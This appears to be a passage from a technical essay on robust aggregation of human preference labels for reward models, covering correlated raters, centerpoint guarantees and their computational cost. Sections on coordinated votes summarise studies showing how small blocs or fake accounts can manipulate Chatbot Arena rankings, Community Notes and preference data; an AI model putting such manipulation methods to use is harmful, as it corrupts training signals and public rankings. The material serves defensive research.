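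Suppose each of N raters' weights on some feature has variance σ², and every pair of raters has the same correlation γ. The variance of their average is the sum of N variances and N(N−1) covariances, divided by N², which comes to σ²(1 + (N−1)γ)/N. Independent raters would give σ²/N. The correlated raters are therefore worth as much as

N / (1 + (N−1)γ)

independent ones. *RoPoLL* uses this formula for panels of LLM judges. As N grows, the effective number levels off at 1/γ, so with a correlation of 0.05 between every pair, no number of raters is worth more than 20 independent ones.

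Human raters are more likely to be correlated within groups, such as the staff of one labelling company. If n raters come in independent groups of m, and members of the same group have correlation ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

For 1,000 raters in groups of 100 with ρ = 0.05, the denominator is 5.95 and the effective number is about 168. A correlation this small is easy to overlook, since differences between groups account for only 5% of the variation in the raters' weights. The table gives the effective number for other groupings of 1,000 raters.

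| Size of each group | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 917 | 690 | 270 |
| 100 | 503 | 168 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 3 |

Recruiting raters from new groups helps much more than recruiting from existing ones. Doubling each of the ten groups from 100 raters to 200 raises the effective number of raters from 168 to 183, while adding ten new groups of 100 raises it to 336.

Replacing 1,000 with 168 in the sampling term raises it from 10 points to 24, so the Tukey median with a sample depth of 45% has a population depth of at least about 21%. This is only a guide, because the formula is exact for averages and depth isn't an average. The formula does apply to the share of raters in one fixed halfspace, which is an average of yes-or-no values, but ρ must then be the correlation between those values. This can be lower than the correlation between the weights. For normally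 distributed weights with a correlation of 0.05, the yes-or-no values for being above the middle have a correlation of about 0.03, which gives an effective number of 241.

A larger problem is that ρ can differ between directions, and depth depends on the worst one. Suppose the groups received different instructions only about caution, so the within-group correlation is 0.45 for caution and zero for the other eight features. The average over the nine features is again 0.05, which gives an effective sample size of 168 raters, but the effective sample size for caution is only 22.

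### Honest mistakes that act like a bloc

With nine features and 1,000 raters, the honest-hull guarantee holds only while fewer than 100 raters are wrong, whatever their motives. Suppose two labelling companies supply 80 raters each, and both tell their staff to mark down any answer that mentions a medicine. Nobody intends any harm, but 160 raters share the error, which is more than the guarantee allows. If their vectors coincide, their shared vector is itself a centerpoint.

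A developer who always takes the Tukey median is better protected if the other 840 raters are symmetric around some point, because that point still has at least 420 raters on every side. But if opinion varies equally in every direction, the earlier formula implies that a group of 16% sharing an error can still reverse any single preference held by fewer than 69% of the others.

Mistaken raters threaten the guarantee when their mistakes point the same way. Suppose instead that each company's raters share one vector, but the two companies err in opposite directions, so that the segment between the two vectors crosses the hull of the other 840. Any halfspace containing both companies' vectors also contains that segment, and so it contains at least one of the other raters. A halfspace that contains only mistaken raters can therefore hold at most 80 of them, too few to allow a centerpoint outside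 the hull, so the guarantee holds even though 160 raters are wrong. It also holds if 160 careless raters make independent mistakes that scatter evenly around a point inside the hull, because a halfspace containing none of the other raters then contains at most half of the careless ones.

Correlation also makes it more likely that many raters are wrong at once. Suppose each of 1,000 raters has a 5% chance of being wrong, so 50 are wrong on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least 100 are wrong is less than one in a hundred million. If the raters work for 50 companies of 20, and everyone in a company is right or wrong together, the chance is 10%. With ten companies of 100, it is 40%, because one wrong company is enough to reach 100.

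Crowdsourcing researchers have modelled workers similarly for some time. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (2013) groups workers who share a source of information. Each source has its own reliability, and each worker may use it well or badly, so careful workers with a bad source will agree with each other and be wrong.

### How correlated raters are

The most direct measurements come from LLM judges. *RoPoLL* reports that two LLM judges' scores typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. The average over all pairs of judges was 0.49 on two of its benchmarks and 0.71 on the third. At those averages, a panel of 13 LLM judges is equivalent to 1.9 or 1.4 independent ones. This probably overstates the problem, because the correlations include agreement between judges who are both accurate, as well as shared error. A closer measure of shared error is the correlation between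 judges in whether they come close to the reference score on the same answers. It was between 0.45 and 0.53 on the two benchmarks where the researchers calculated it.

*RoPoLL* also proves a bound on the geometric median's distance from the truth. Correlation does not change this bound, but it lowers the guaranteed probability that the bound holds. That probability is at least 1 − 1/(β²N′), where N′ is the effective number of LLM judges and β is a safety margin smaller than one half. If the correlation is 0.25 or more, N′ never exceeds 4, so this expression is negative for a panel of any size and guarantees nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is uninformative for their own panels of three.

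Nobody seems to have published the within-group correlation of human preference raters who share an employer or a guideline. The closest evidence on the effect of instructions comes from writing tasks. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) compared the example questions in crowd workers' instructions with the questions the workers then wrote. In one dataset, the phrase "What is" appeared in 57% of the examples and 48% of the workers' questions. Datasets for similar tasks had different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions, and in five datasets the pattern was even more common in the workers' writing than in the instructions. Choosing between two answers leaves less room for imitation than writing a question, so the effect on preference labels may be smaller.

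AI tools can have a similar effect on people who work separately. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as distrust of vaccines, with five people tagging each excerpt. Majorities chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested tags when workers couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when other workers could. The share chosen by all five people rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The number of excerpts given one tag, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

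The experiment shows that five people who have seen the same suggestions are worth fewer than five independent raters. It doesn't show that the suggestions were wrong, because themes are partly a matter of interpretation. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports a smaller effect among people labelling ambiguous videos. Those who saw AI suggestions agreed with each other at 0.67, compared with 0.62 for those who didn't, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with a separate human consensus barely changed (0.64 against 0.63). Some of the extra agreement may be harmless, for example if the suggestions only helped people mark the same start and end times.

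Raters may also use AI without telling anyone. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for written answers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model, and about a third of those 44 were alerted by how similar different workers' answers were. Earlier studies they cite estimate that roughly a third of crowd workers use language models for such tasks. Raters have less reason to use AI to pick one of two answers, since picking takes less effort than writing, but a copied choice also leaves no writing style to detect. If a third of 1,000 raters copied their choices from the same model, there would be more than three times as many of them as the limit for nine features allows.

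### Coordinated votes on open platforms

Open platforms give some idea of what raters could do by deliberately coordinating, although most of the evidence comes from simulations. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, anyone can compare two anonymous answers, and a Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled votes ranks the models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that roughly a thousand coordinated votes could change a leading model's position if the site had no defences. At the time, the platform had collected millions of votes, and its operators knew of no actual attempt.

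In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched a public set of 57,477 votes for those that most affected the ranking. Reversing three of these votes, or deleting five, changed which model came first, while random changes barely affected the ranking. This suggests the top two models were almost tied. Rankings from other datasets were harder to change, and one needed 46 reversals among only 3,355 votes. Across datasets, making one model overtake another by more than the statistical uncertainty took on average about 13 times as many changes as making it overtake at all. These results concern pooled votes, and no one has tried a centerpoint on a leaderboard.

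Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is closer to the per-rater method because it estimates each user's viewpoint from their past ratings. Users write notes on misleading posts, and others rate whether the notes are helpful. An algorithm places users along a single dimension, which usually corresponds to political leaning. It displays a note only if users at different points on that dimension find the note helpful, an approach researchers call bridging.

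*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X staff, found that coordinated accounts can exploit this approach. Because the algorithm infers users' views from their ratings, these accounts can appear to hold different views and then support the same note. In simulations of the core algorithm without X's other safeguards, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the display threshold.

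A bloc would gain less from this trick against a centerpoint. Below the limit, the honest-hull guarantee holds wherever the bloc's vectors are, so looking diverse gives its members no extra protection or influence under that guarantee. But it could mislead a developer who estimates correlation from the labels into concluding that the raters are independent.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests the algorithm on simulated data with 10,750 raters. A coordinated group of 5% to 20% of the raters could suppress helpful notes of a particular political leaning. Raters who share an aim can do as much damage without coordinating. In another simulation, each bad rater independently marked down any note that seemed helpful. When these raters made up about 12% of the total and did this consistently, the algorithm published none of the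 helpful notes. The algorithm filters out raters who often contradict its verdicts. This worked well while bad raters were few, but it failed at about 12% because by then they had changed the verdicts.

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X has since tightened its rating thresholds and that nobody has formally described what bridging guarantees. A centerpoint is easier to assess in that respect, because a developer can calculate its limit in advance.

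### Identity checks and random invitations

A rule that uses only the raters' vectors can't distinguish a bloc from a sincere minority, so stronger protection requires other information, most obviously verified identity. Chatbot Arena's defences include logins, limits on voting speed, and bot-blocking software. These measures make adding false raters more expensive, but the cost can still be low. Selvam and colleagues estimate that keeping a phone-verified account on X costs about $3 a month. With 900 honest raters and nine features, 100 fake accounts are enough to reach the centerpoint's limit, which would cost about $300 a month. Stricter checks raise the cost but also exclude some legitimate raters.

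Identity checks can only stop mislabelling by fake raters, not by real people who take bribes or follow a mistaken guideline.

A developer can also stop a bloc from choosing whether to take part. X now recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. A developer using a centerpoint could similarly invite raters at random from a large verified pool. If a bloc makes up 1% of 100,000 people, a random 1,000 will include about ten of its members, far below the limit of 99 for nine features. This assumes that everyone is equally likely to accept. If every bloc member accepts but only a tenth of the others do, the bloc will have about 92 of the 1,000 places.

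### Questions with known answers

Another old method is to mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) uses a small number of these questions to select workers, and finds that a few good workers can be at least as accurate as a larger group. Suppose raters must get at least eight out of ten right to pass. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, and someone who guesses has a chance of about 5%.

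The method assumes that the check questions have right answers and that people who do well on them also label honestly elsewhere. A bloc can answer the obvious questions correctly and save its false labels for the comparisons it cares about. Shared influence can also go undetected. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 11.6% of answers to the check questions were wrong. Seeing AI suggestions made no significant difference to that rate, although it greatly changed the other answers. A check question would reveal a mistaken guideline only if it tested the mistake and the developer had the right answer.

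### Counting groups instead of accounts

Taking a centerpoint of one vector per group, as in the earlier clustering scheme, also helps when raters in the same group tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the two companies with 80 raters each are mistaken, and the other 840 raters work for 42 companies of 20. The 160 mistaken raters exceed the limit of 99 that applies when each rater contributes a vector. If each company contributes one vector instead, two of the 44 are wrong, and with nine features a centerpoint tolerates four.

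This works only with many groups. With ten companies and nine features, a centerpoint tolerates no bad companies. Equal votes for groups also give raters in small companies more influence than raters in large ones. A compromise is to weight each company by its effective number of raters. With ρ = 0.05, a company of 80 raters counts as 16 and a company of 20 counts as 10, so the two mistaken companies have a combined weight of 32 out of 463, below the limit of 46. The proof of the guarantee still applies, because a rater with a weight of 5 has the same effect on depth as five raters at the same point.

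Both versions assume that the developer knows the real groups and that mistakes don't spread between them. If the developer wrote the bad guideline, or if all the companies use the same AI tool, the groups will make the same mistakes.

X tries to find groups by looking for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. This makes it harder to use the same accounts repeatedly. But it only works if coordination leaves a visible pattern, and sincere people with similar views can leave one too.

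### Demographic reweighting

Reweighting addresses a different problem, which is that volunteer raters may not resemble the population. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies to draw from PRISM's raters a panel that matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. One version of their method trains only on the panel's comparisons, while another keeps all the raters and weights each by their chance of being chosen. In both versions, raters gain no extra influence by labelling more comparisons.

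The researchers tested the resulting models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, against 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had helped to write. With all six methods of combining the rankings, the panel version came first and the weighted version beat ordinary training on everyone. The improvement was greater for larger models.

The method assumes that raters report their traits truthfully, that the developer has chosen the right population to match, and that raters with a given trait resemble other people who have it. It doesn't address coordination, and a centerpoint tolerates fewer bad raters when the panel is smaller. The largest panel that met the quotas had 145 people, so with nine features a centerpoint of their vectors would tolerate only 14 bad raters.

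Weighting everyone keeps more data but can increase a bloc's influence. Suppose a group makes up half the population but only 100 of 1,000 raters. Each of those 100 raters then gets a weight of 5, and each of the others gets about 0.56. For an average, these uneven weights reduce the effective number of raters to 360, even if all the raters are independent. A bloc of 20 people who claim to belong to the underrepresented group would be 2% of the raters but hold 10% of the total weight, enough to reach the limit for nine features.

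## What it costs to compute a centerpoint

For 1,000 raters, a computer can find an exact centerpoint when the data has five or six features, but not when it has ten. A developer with more features has to use an approximate centerpoint, which has a lower guaranteed depth and so tolerates a smaller bloc of coordinated mislabellers.

### Exact centerpoints

With n raters and d features, a centerpoint lies in the convex hull of every group of more than dn/(d+1) raters. Each flat face of these hulls passes through d raters, so a centerpoint must satisfy about one linear inequality for every choice of d raters. Linear programming can find a point that satisfies them all. Clarkson, Eppstein and colleagues (1996), in *Approximating Center Points with Iterated Radon Points*, point out that 500 points in three dimensions give about 20 million inequalities. For 1,000 raters with ten features, there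 are more than 10^23.

Chan's randomised algorithm, which computes a Tukey median, reduces the time to the order of n^(d−1) steps, according to *Approximating Tverberg Points in Linear Time for Any Fixed Dimension* (Mulzer and Werner, 2011). The table applies this formula to 1,000 raters, ignoring constants.

| Features | Steps | Time at a billion steps a second | Largest bloc tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
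| 3 | 10^6 | a millisecond | 249 |
| 5 | 10^12 | 17 minutes | 166 |
| 6 | 10^15 | 12 days | 142 |
| 7 | 10^18 | 32 years | 124 |
| 10 | 10^27 | 32 billion years | 90 |

Checking a proposed centerpoint isn't much easier. *Fast implementation of the Tukey depth* (Liu, 2014) gives a method for computing the exact depth of a single point, but it takes on the order of n^(d−1) log n steps, which is no faster than Chan's algorithm.

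There is a theoretical reason for this. Naming one halfspace that contains a location and too few raters proves that the location is not a centerpoint, but nobody knows an equally short proof that works for every centerpoint. Brandenburg, De Loera and Meroni (2026) note in *From Ham-Sandwich to Centerpoints* that testing whether a location is a centerpoint is coNP-complete when the number of features can vary. A test that ran in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, would therefore prove that P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect.

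This doesn't prove that finding a centerpoint is equally hard, because an algorithm might construct one without being able to test whether an arbitrary point is a centerpoint. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find one appears to be an open question.

### A lower bound that has lost its support

To find a location's depth, we look for a direction in which as many raters as possible lie strictly behind the location. Each rater contributes one linear inequality, and the task is to satisfy as many inequalities as possible at once. In *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension*, Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote (2009) prove a lower bound for the closely related problem with general linear inequalities, which take the form needed for depth if we add one feature. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can solve this general problem in n^o(d)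 steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than d.

The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI released a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent one. The n^o(d) bound therefore no longer has a proof. For example, the argument no longer rules out a method that takes n^√d steps, which is about three billion for 1,000 raters and ten features.

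But the refutation doesn't provide such a method, and it doesn't affect calculations of practical size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

The coNP-completeness of testing a centerpoint doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Giannopoulos and colleagues also showed, without that hypothesis, that the inequality problem is W[1]-hard in the number of features, d. A method that keeps d out of the exponent of n, with a running time such as 2^d × n², is therefore very unlikely, because it would also give a fast way to find cliques, which are groups in a network whose members are all linked to each other. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* re-proves lower bounds that used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis by assuming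 only that no such method for cliques exists. The same approach might restore the bound for depth.

*Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth* (2019) also cites a lower bound of order n log n for computing the greatest depth. This bound doesn't need the hypothesis, but for 1,000 raters it comes to only about 10,000 steps.

### Iterated Radon points

The main approximate method uses Radon's theorem, that any d+2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. Any point in the intersection is called a Radon point. Suppose four raters have the weights (0, 0), (3, 3), (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) on two features. The segment joining the first two crosses the segment joining the last two at (1, 1), which is the Radon point of the four.

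A computer finds it by solving a small system of linear equations for multipliers, one per rater and not all zero, that add up to zero and make the weighted sum of the vectors zero. Here 2, 1, −1 and −2 work. The raters with positive multipliers form one group and those with negative multipliers form the other. The weighted average of each group is (1, 1).

Every halfspace that contains a Radon point also contains at least one point from each of the two groups. If it contained no points from one group, it would contain no part of that group's convex hull, and the Radon point lies in that hull. So every such halfspace contains at least two of the d+2 points.

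Clarkson and colleagues apply this repeatedly.

1. Draw d+2 raters at random and compute their Radon point.
2. Do the same with many other random draws, to get a new set of points.
3. Treat the new points as if they were raters, and repeat steps 1 and 2 for several rounds.
4. Return one of the final points.

With one feature, each draw has three raters, and their Radon point is the middle of the three weights because it lies between the other two. The algorithm then takes medians of three, medians of those medians, and so on. Suppose a share x of the raters have weights below some value. The median of three random raters is below that value only if at least two of the three are, which has probability

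3x² − 2x³

If x is 10%, this probability is 2.8% after one round, 0.23% after two and 0.0016% after three. If x is 40%, it falls more slowly, to 35%, 28%, 20% and 10% over four rounds. Any share below one half shrinks towards zero, whichever end it is counted from, so the result approaches the ordinary median.

With more features, a Radon point can land in a halfspace only if at least two of its d+2 inputs are there. There are (d+2)(d+1)/2 pairs of inputs, so if the halfspace holds a share x of the points, the probability is at most

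(d+1)(d+2)/2 × x²

For ten features, this bound is 66x². A halfspace with 0.5% of the raters contains at most about 0.17% of the points after one round, 0.018% after two and 0.0002% after three. The final point must avoid every halfspace that holds too few raters, and there can be more than 10^23 of these, so the probability that it lands in any given one has to be extremely small.

The argument fails when x is above 1/66, because 66x² is then larger than x. For d features, the guaranteed depth is therefore limited to 2/((d+1)(d+2)), which shrinks roughly as 1/d². The depth of an exact centerpoint shrinks only as 1/(d+1).

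### Faster and deeper approximations

The simplest version of the method uses a tree in which every Radon point is computed from fresh inputs. It can reach any depth below 2/((d+1)(d+2)), but each extra round multiplies the number of draws by d+2. Clarkson and colleagues give a layered version that reuses the points from each round in the next, which makes the running time polynomial in d. It guarantees a depth of 2/(3e(d+1)(d+2)), where e is about 2.72, and its running time grows as d^9, ignoring logarithmic factors.

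*Journey to the Center of the Point Set* (Har-Peled and Jones, 2019) raises the depth to roughly 1/(d+2)² and reduces the time to d^7. Its algorithm repeatedly computes the Radon point of d+2 random points, adds it to the set and deletes a random point. The paper compares this process to drawing balls from an urn, with the points in one shallow halfspace coloured red. If 6 of 1,000 points are red and there are ten features, the next Radon point is red with probability at most about 0.24%, while the deleted point is red with probability 0.6%. The number of red points is therefore more likely to fall than to rise, and it eventually reaches zero.

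In 2024, Cherapanamjeri published a polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee of order 1/d, the same order as an exact centerpoint, but under a weaker definition that lets the result lie up to a distance ε inside a halfspace that holds too few raters. This can greatly reduce the result's depth, since a point just outside the raters' convex hull has depth zero however close it is. The weaker guarantee may still be acceptable for a reward model. If the bloc is small enough, the result is within ε of the honest raters' convex hull, and the error in estimating raters' positions from their labels is often larger than any reasonable ε.

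The algorithm's running time is the greater obstacle. Dutta and Pisula (2026) calculate in *Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension* that it takes 2^80 × (d/ε)^16 steps, each a substantial calculation. With ten features (d = 10) and ε as large as 1, that is more than 10^40 steps, far more than the exact method needs for 1,000 raters.

Dutta and Pisula instead improve the basic step. They replace Radon points with Tverberg points, which come from splitting the inputs into s groups whose hulls all meet, instead of only two. Every halfspace containing a Tverberg point has at least one input from each group, so s inputs have to lie in a shallow halfspace before the new point can. With s of order log d, a random split usually works if there are enough inputs, and linear programming finds the common point. The resulting depth is

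c / (d log d log log d)

for some positive constant c. This satisfies the usual definition of depth, and the time grows as d^5.5, ignoring logarithms. It also depends on how many digits the raters' weights have, because the algorithm solves linear programs.

da Fonseca and Dutta (2026), in *Centerpoints with Few Radon Points*, return to Radon points and reduce the number of rounds. Earlier proofs for the polynomial-time versions ensured that every point in the final set was deep, and removing the last few bad points took most of the time. da Fonseca and Dutta output only one Radon point, so the last set may still contain some bad points as long as two random ones are very unlikely to share a shallow halfspace. The time falls to d^6, or d^5.37 with the fastest known matrix multiplication. The guaranteed depth is 1/(4(d+1)(d+2)), about a quarter of what Har-Peled and Jones achieve. They also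 speed up the Tverberg method by reducing the number of linear programs from about d³ to d².

Their proofs assume that no d+1 raters' vectors lie on one hyperplane. A bloc of raters with identical vectors would violate this assumption, so a developer would first have to add a tiny random change to each vector.

### From depth to attackers

For an approximate centerpoint of depth β, the honest-hull guarantee holds only against blocs of fewer than βn members. The table applies this limit to 1,000 raters with ten features. The running times omit logarithmic factors, and the depths for the urn and the single-output method omit a small loss that the developer can choose.

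| Method | Guaranteed depth | Growth of running time | Largest bloc tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact centerpoint | 1/(d+1) | n^(d−1) | 90 |
| Tree of Radon points (1996) | just under 2/((d+1)(d+2)) | d to a power of order log d | up to 15 |
| Layers of Radon points (1996) | 2/(3e(d+1)(d+2)) | d^9 | 1 |
| Radon's urn (2019) | 1/(d+2)² | d^7 | 6 |
| Cherapanamjeri's method (2024) | order 1/d, weaker definition | polynomial, high power | no figure |
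| Tverberg points (2026) | c/(d log d log log d) | d^5.5, and depends on digits | no figure |
| Layers with a single output (2026) | 1/(4(d+1)(d+2)) | d^6 | 1 |

For Tverberg points, the formula gives a tolerance of about 52c attackers, where c is a positive constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. If c is below 0.019, the method guarantees nothing. The constant is probably small. In da Fonseca and Dutta's version with three groups and ten features, each Tverberg point needs 436 inputs but is guaranteed to have only three of them on every side. A Radon point needs 12 inputs and is guaranteed to have two on every side. Tverberg points may therefore have an advantage only with far more features.

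The growth rates can also mislead at ten features, where the oldest version, the tree, looks like the better choice. By Clarkson and colleagues' formula, a tree with seven rounds uses about 3.3 million Radon points and has at least a 99% chance of tolerating eight attackers among 1,000 raters. With the settings in da Fonseca and Dutta's proof, the newest method needs about 2.7 million Radon points for the same reliability but tolerates only one attacker. An eighth round would raise the tree's tolerance to 11 attackers and take about 39 million Radon points, or roughly 40 seconds at a billion steps a second.

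The tree becomes impractical as features are added. With 100,000 raters and 99 features, an exact centerpoint would tolerate 999 attackers, the urn method tolerates nine, and the single-output method tolerates two. A tree that tolerated nine attackers, like the urn method, would need about 10^20 Radon points. With 4,095 features, the urn method needs almost 17 million raters to withstand a single attacker, compared with 4,097 for an exact centerpoint.

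Reducing the number of features helps more than choosing a better approximation. If six features describe the raters' disagreements as well as ten do, a developer can feasibly compute an exact centerpoint, which tolerates 142 attackers among 1,000 raters.

### Depth on typical data

These guarantees are for the worst case, and the actual depth can be much higher. Clarkson and colleagues tested their tree on mesh data, the grids of points that engineers use in simulations. With 800 sample points in three dimensions, it found a location of depth 40% in 95% of cases. The tree's guarantee in three dimensions is just under 10%, and the centerpoint theorem guarantees only 25%. Results in four dimensions were similar with 1,000 sample points.

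Part of the gap comes from the proof, which assumes that a Radon point lies in a shallow halfspace whenever two of its inputs do, although it often lies nearer the middle. The data also contribute to the gap, because mesh points fill a region fairly evenly, which makes the greatest possible depth high. For equal clusters at the corners of a simplex, no algorithm could find a point of depth greater than 1/(d+1).

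A developer could rely on the greater depth only after measuring it. The usual shortcut is to try many random directions and take the smallest share of raters found on the far side of the location. This may overestimate the depth but never underestimate it, because the test may miss the worst direction. *On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth* (Briend, Lugosi and Oliveira, 2023) analyzes this shortcut for log-concave data with equal variance in every direction. A polynomial number of directions is enough for locations whose depth is near one half or near zero, but locations in between require exponentially many.

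Suppose a very large group of raters follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A point 1.28 from the center then has a depth of 10%. With ten features, 1,000 random directions would give an estimate of about 14%, but with 100 features the estimate would be about 34%, and a million directions would lower it only to about 28%. The estimates are too high because most random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to the direction that determines the depth, so this test could easily miss a bloc that pushes the result in one particular direction.

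Heuristics for finding the Tukey median have a similar weakness. *Approximate Calculation of Tukey's Depth and Median with High-Dimensional Data* (Bogićević and Merkle, 2018) uses balls instead of halfspaces. The algorithm centers a ball on each data point and makes it just large enough to contain a chosen share of the data. It keeps the points that lie in every ball, then shrinks the balls until at most one point remains. Running time grows linearly with the number of features and roughly with the square of the number of raters, so even 4,096 features would be manageable.

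They tested its accuracy on samples from a normal distribution, where the true median is known. The tests show that the method is fast and can work on well-behaved data, but they don't establish a minimum depth for data that an attacker has altered. The basic version's answer is also always one of the data points. When there are many features, honest raters are rarely near the center, so this could favour a bloc that reports a moderate vector. Adding random artificial points, as Bogićević and Merkle suggest for sparse data, would reduce this problem, but random points seldom land near the center either.

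### Results that come with a proof

Most of the approximate algorithms above are randomised and have a small chance of returning a point that is too shallow. A developer can make that chance tiny by adding rounds, but can't efficiently confirm that a particular run succeeded.

*Approximate Centerpoints with Proofs* (Miller and Sheehy, 2010) gives a deterministic version of the Radon method that also outputs a proof of the result's minimum depth, which can be checked in polynomial time. The proof is a list of disjoint groups of raters whose convex hulls all contain the result. Every halfspace containing the result must include at least one rater from each group, so the result's depth is at least the number of groups. This doesn't contradict the coNP-completeness of testing, because a point can be deeper than any such list shows.

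For 1,000 raters with ten features, the formula that Mulzer and Werner report gives five groups of 11 raters, which is enough to tolerate four attackers. Checking the result requires the 55 raters' vectors, the weights that average each group to the result, and about 550 multiplications. Outsiders could verify the developer's calculation this way, but they would have to see those vectors and trust that they match the labels.

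Mulzer and Werner also give a deterministic algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of raters when the number of features is fixed. It guarantees n/(4(d+1)³) groups, rounded up. In this example that is one group, which certifies no tolerance to attackers. Tverberg's theorem guarantees that any 1,000 raters with ten features can be divided into 91 groups whose hulls share a point, enough to certify the full tolerance of 90 attackers, but nobody knows how to find such groups in polynomial time.
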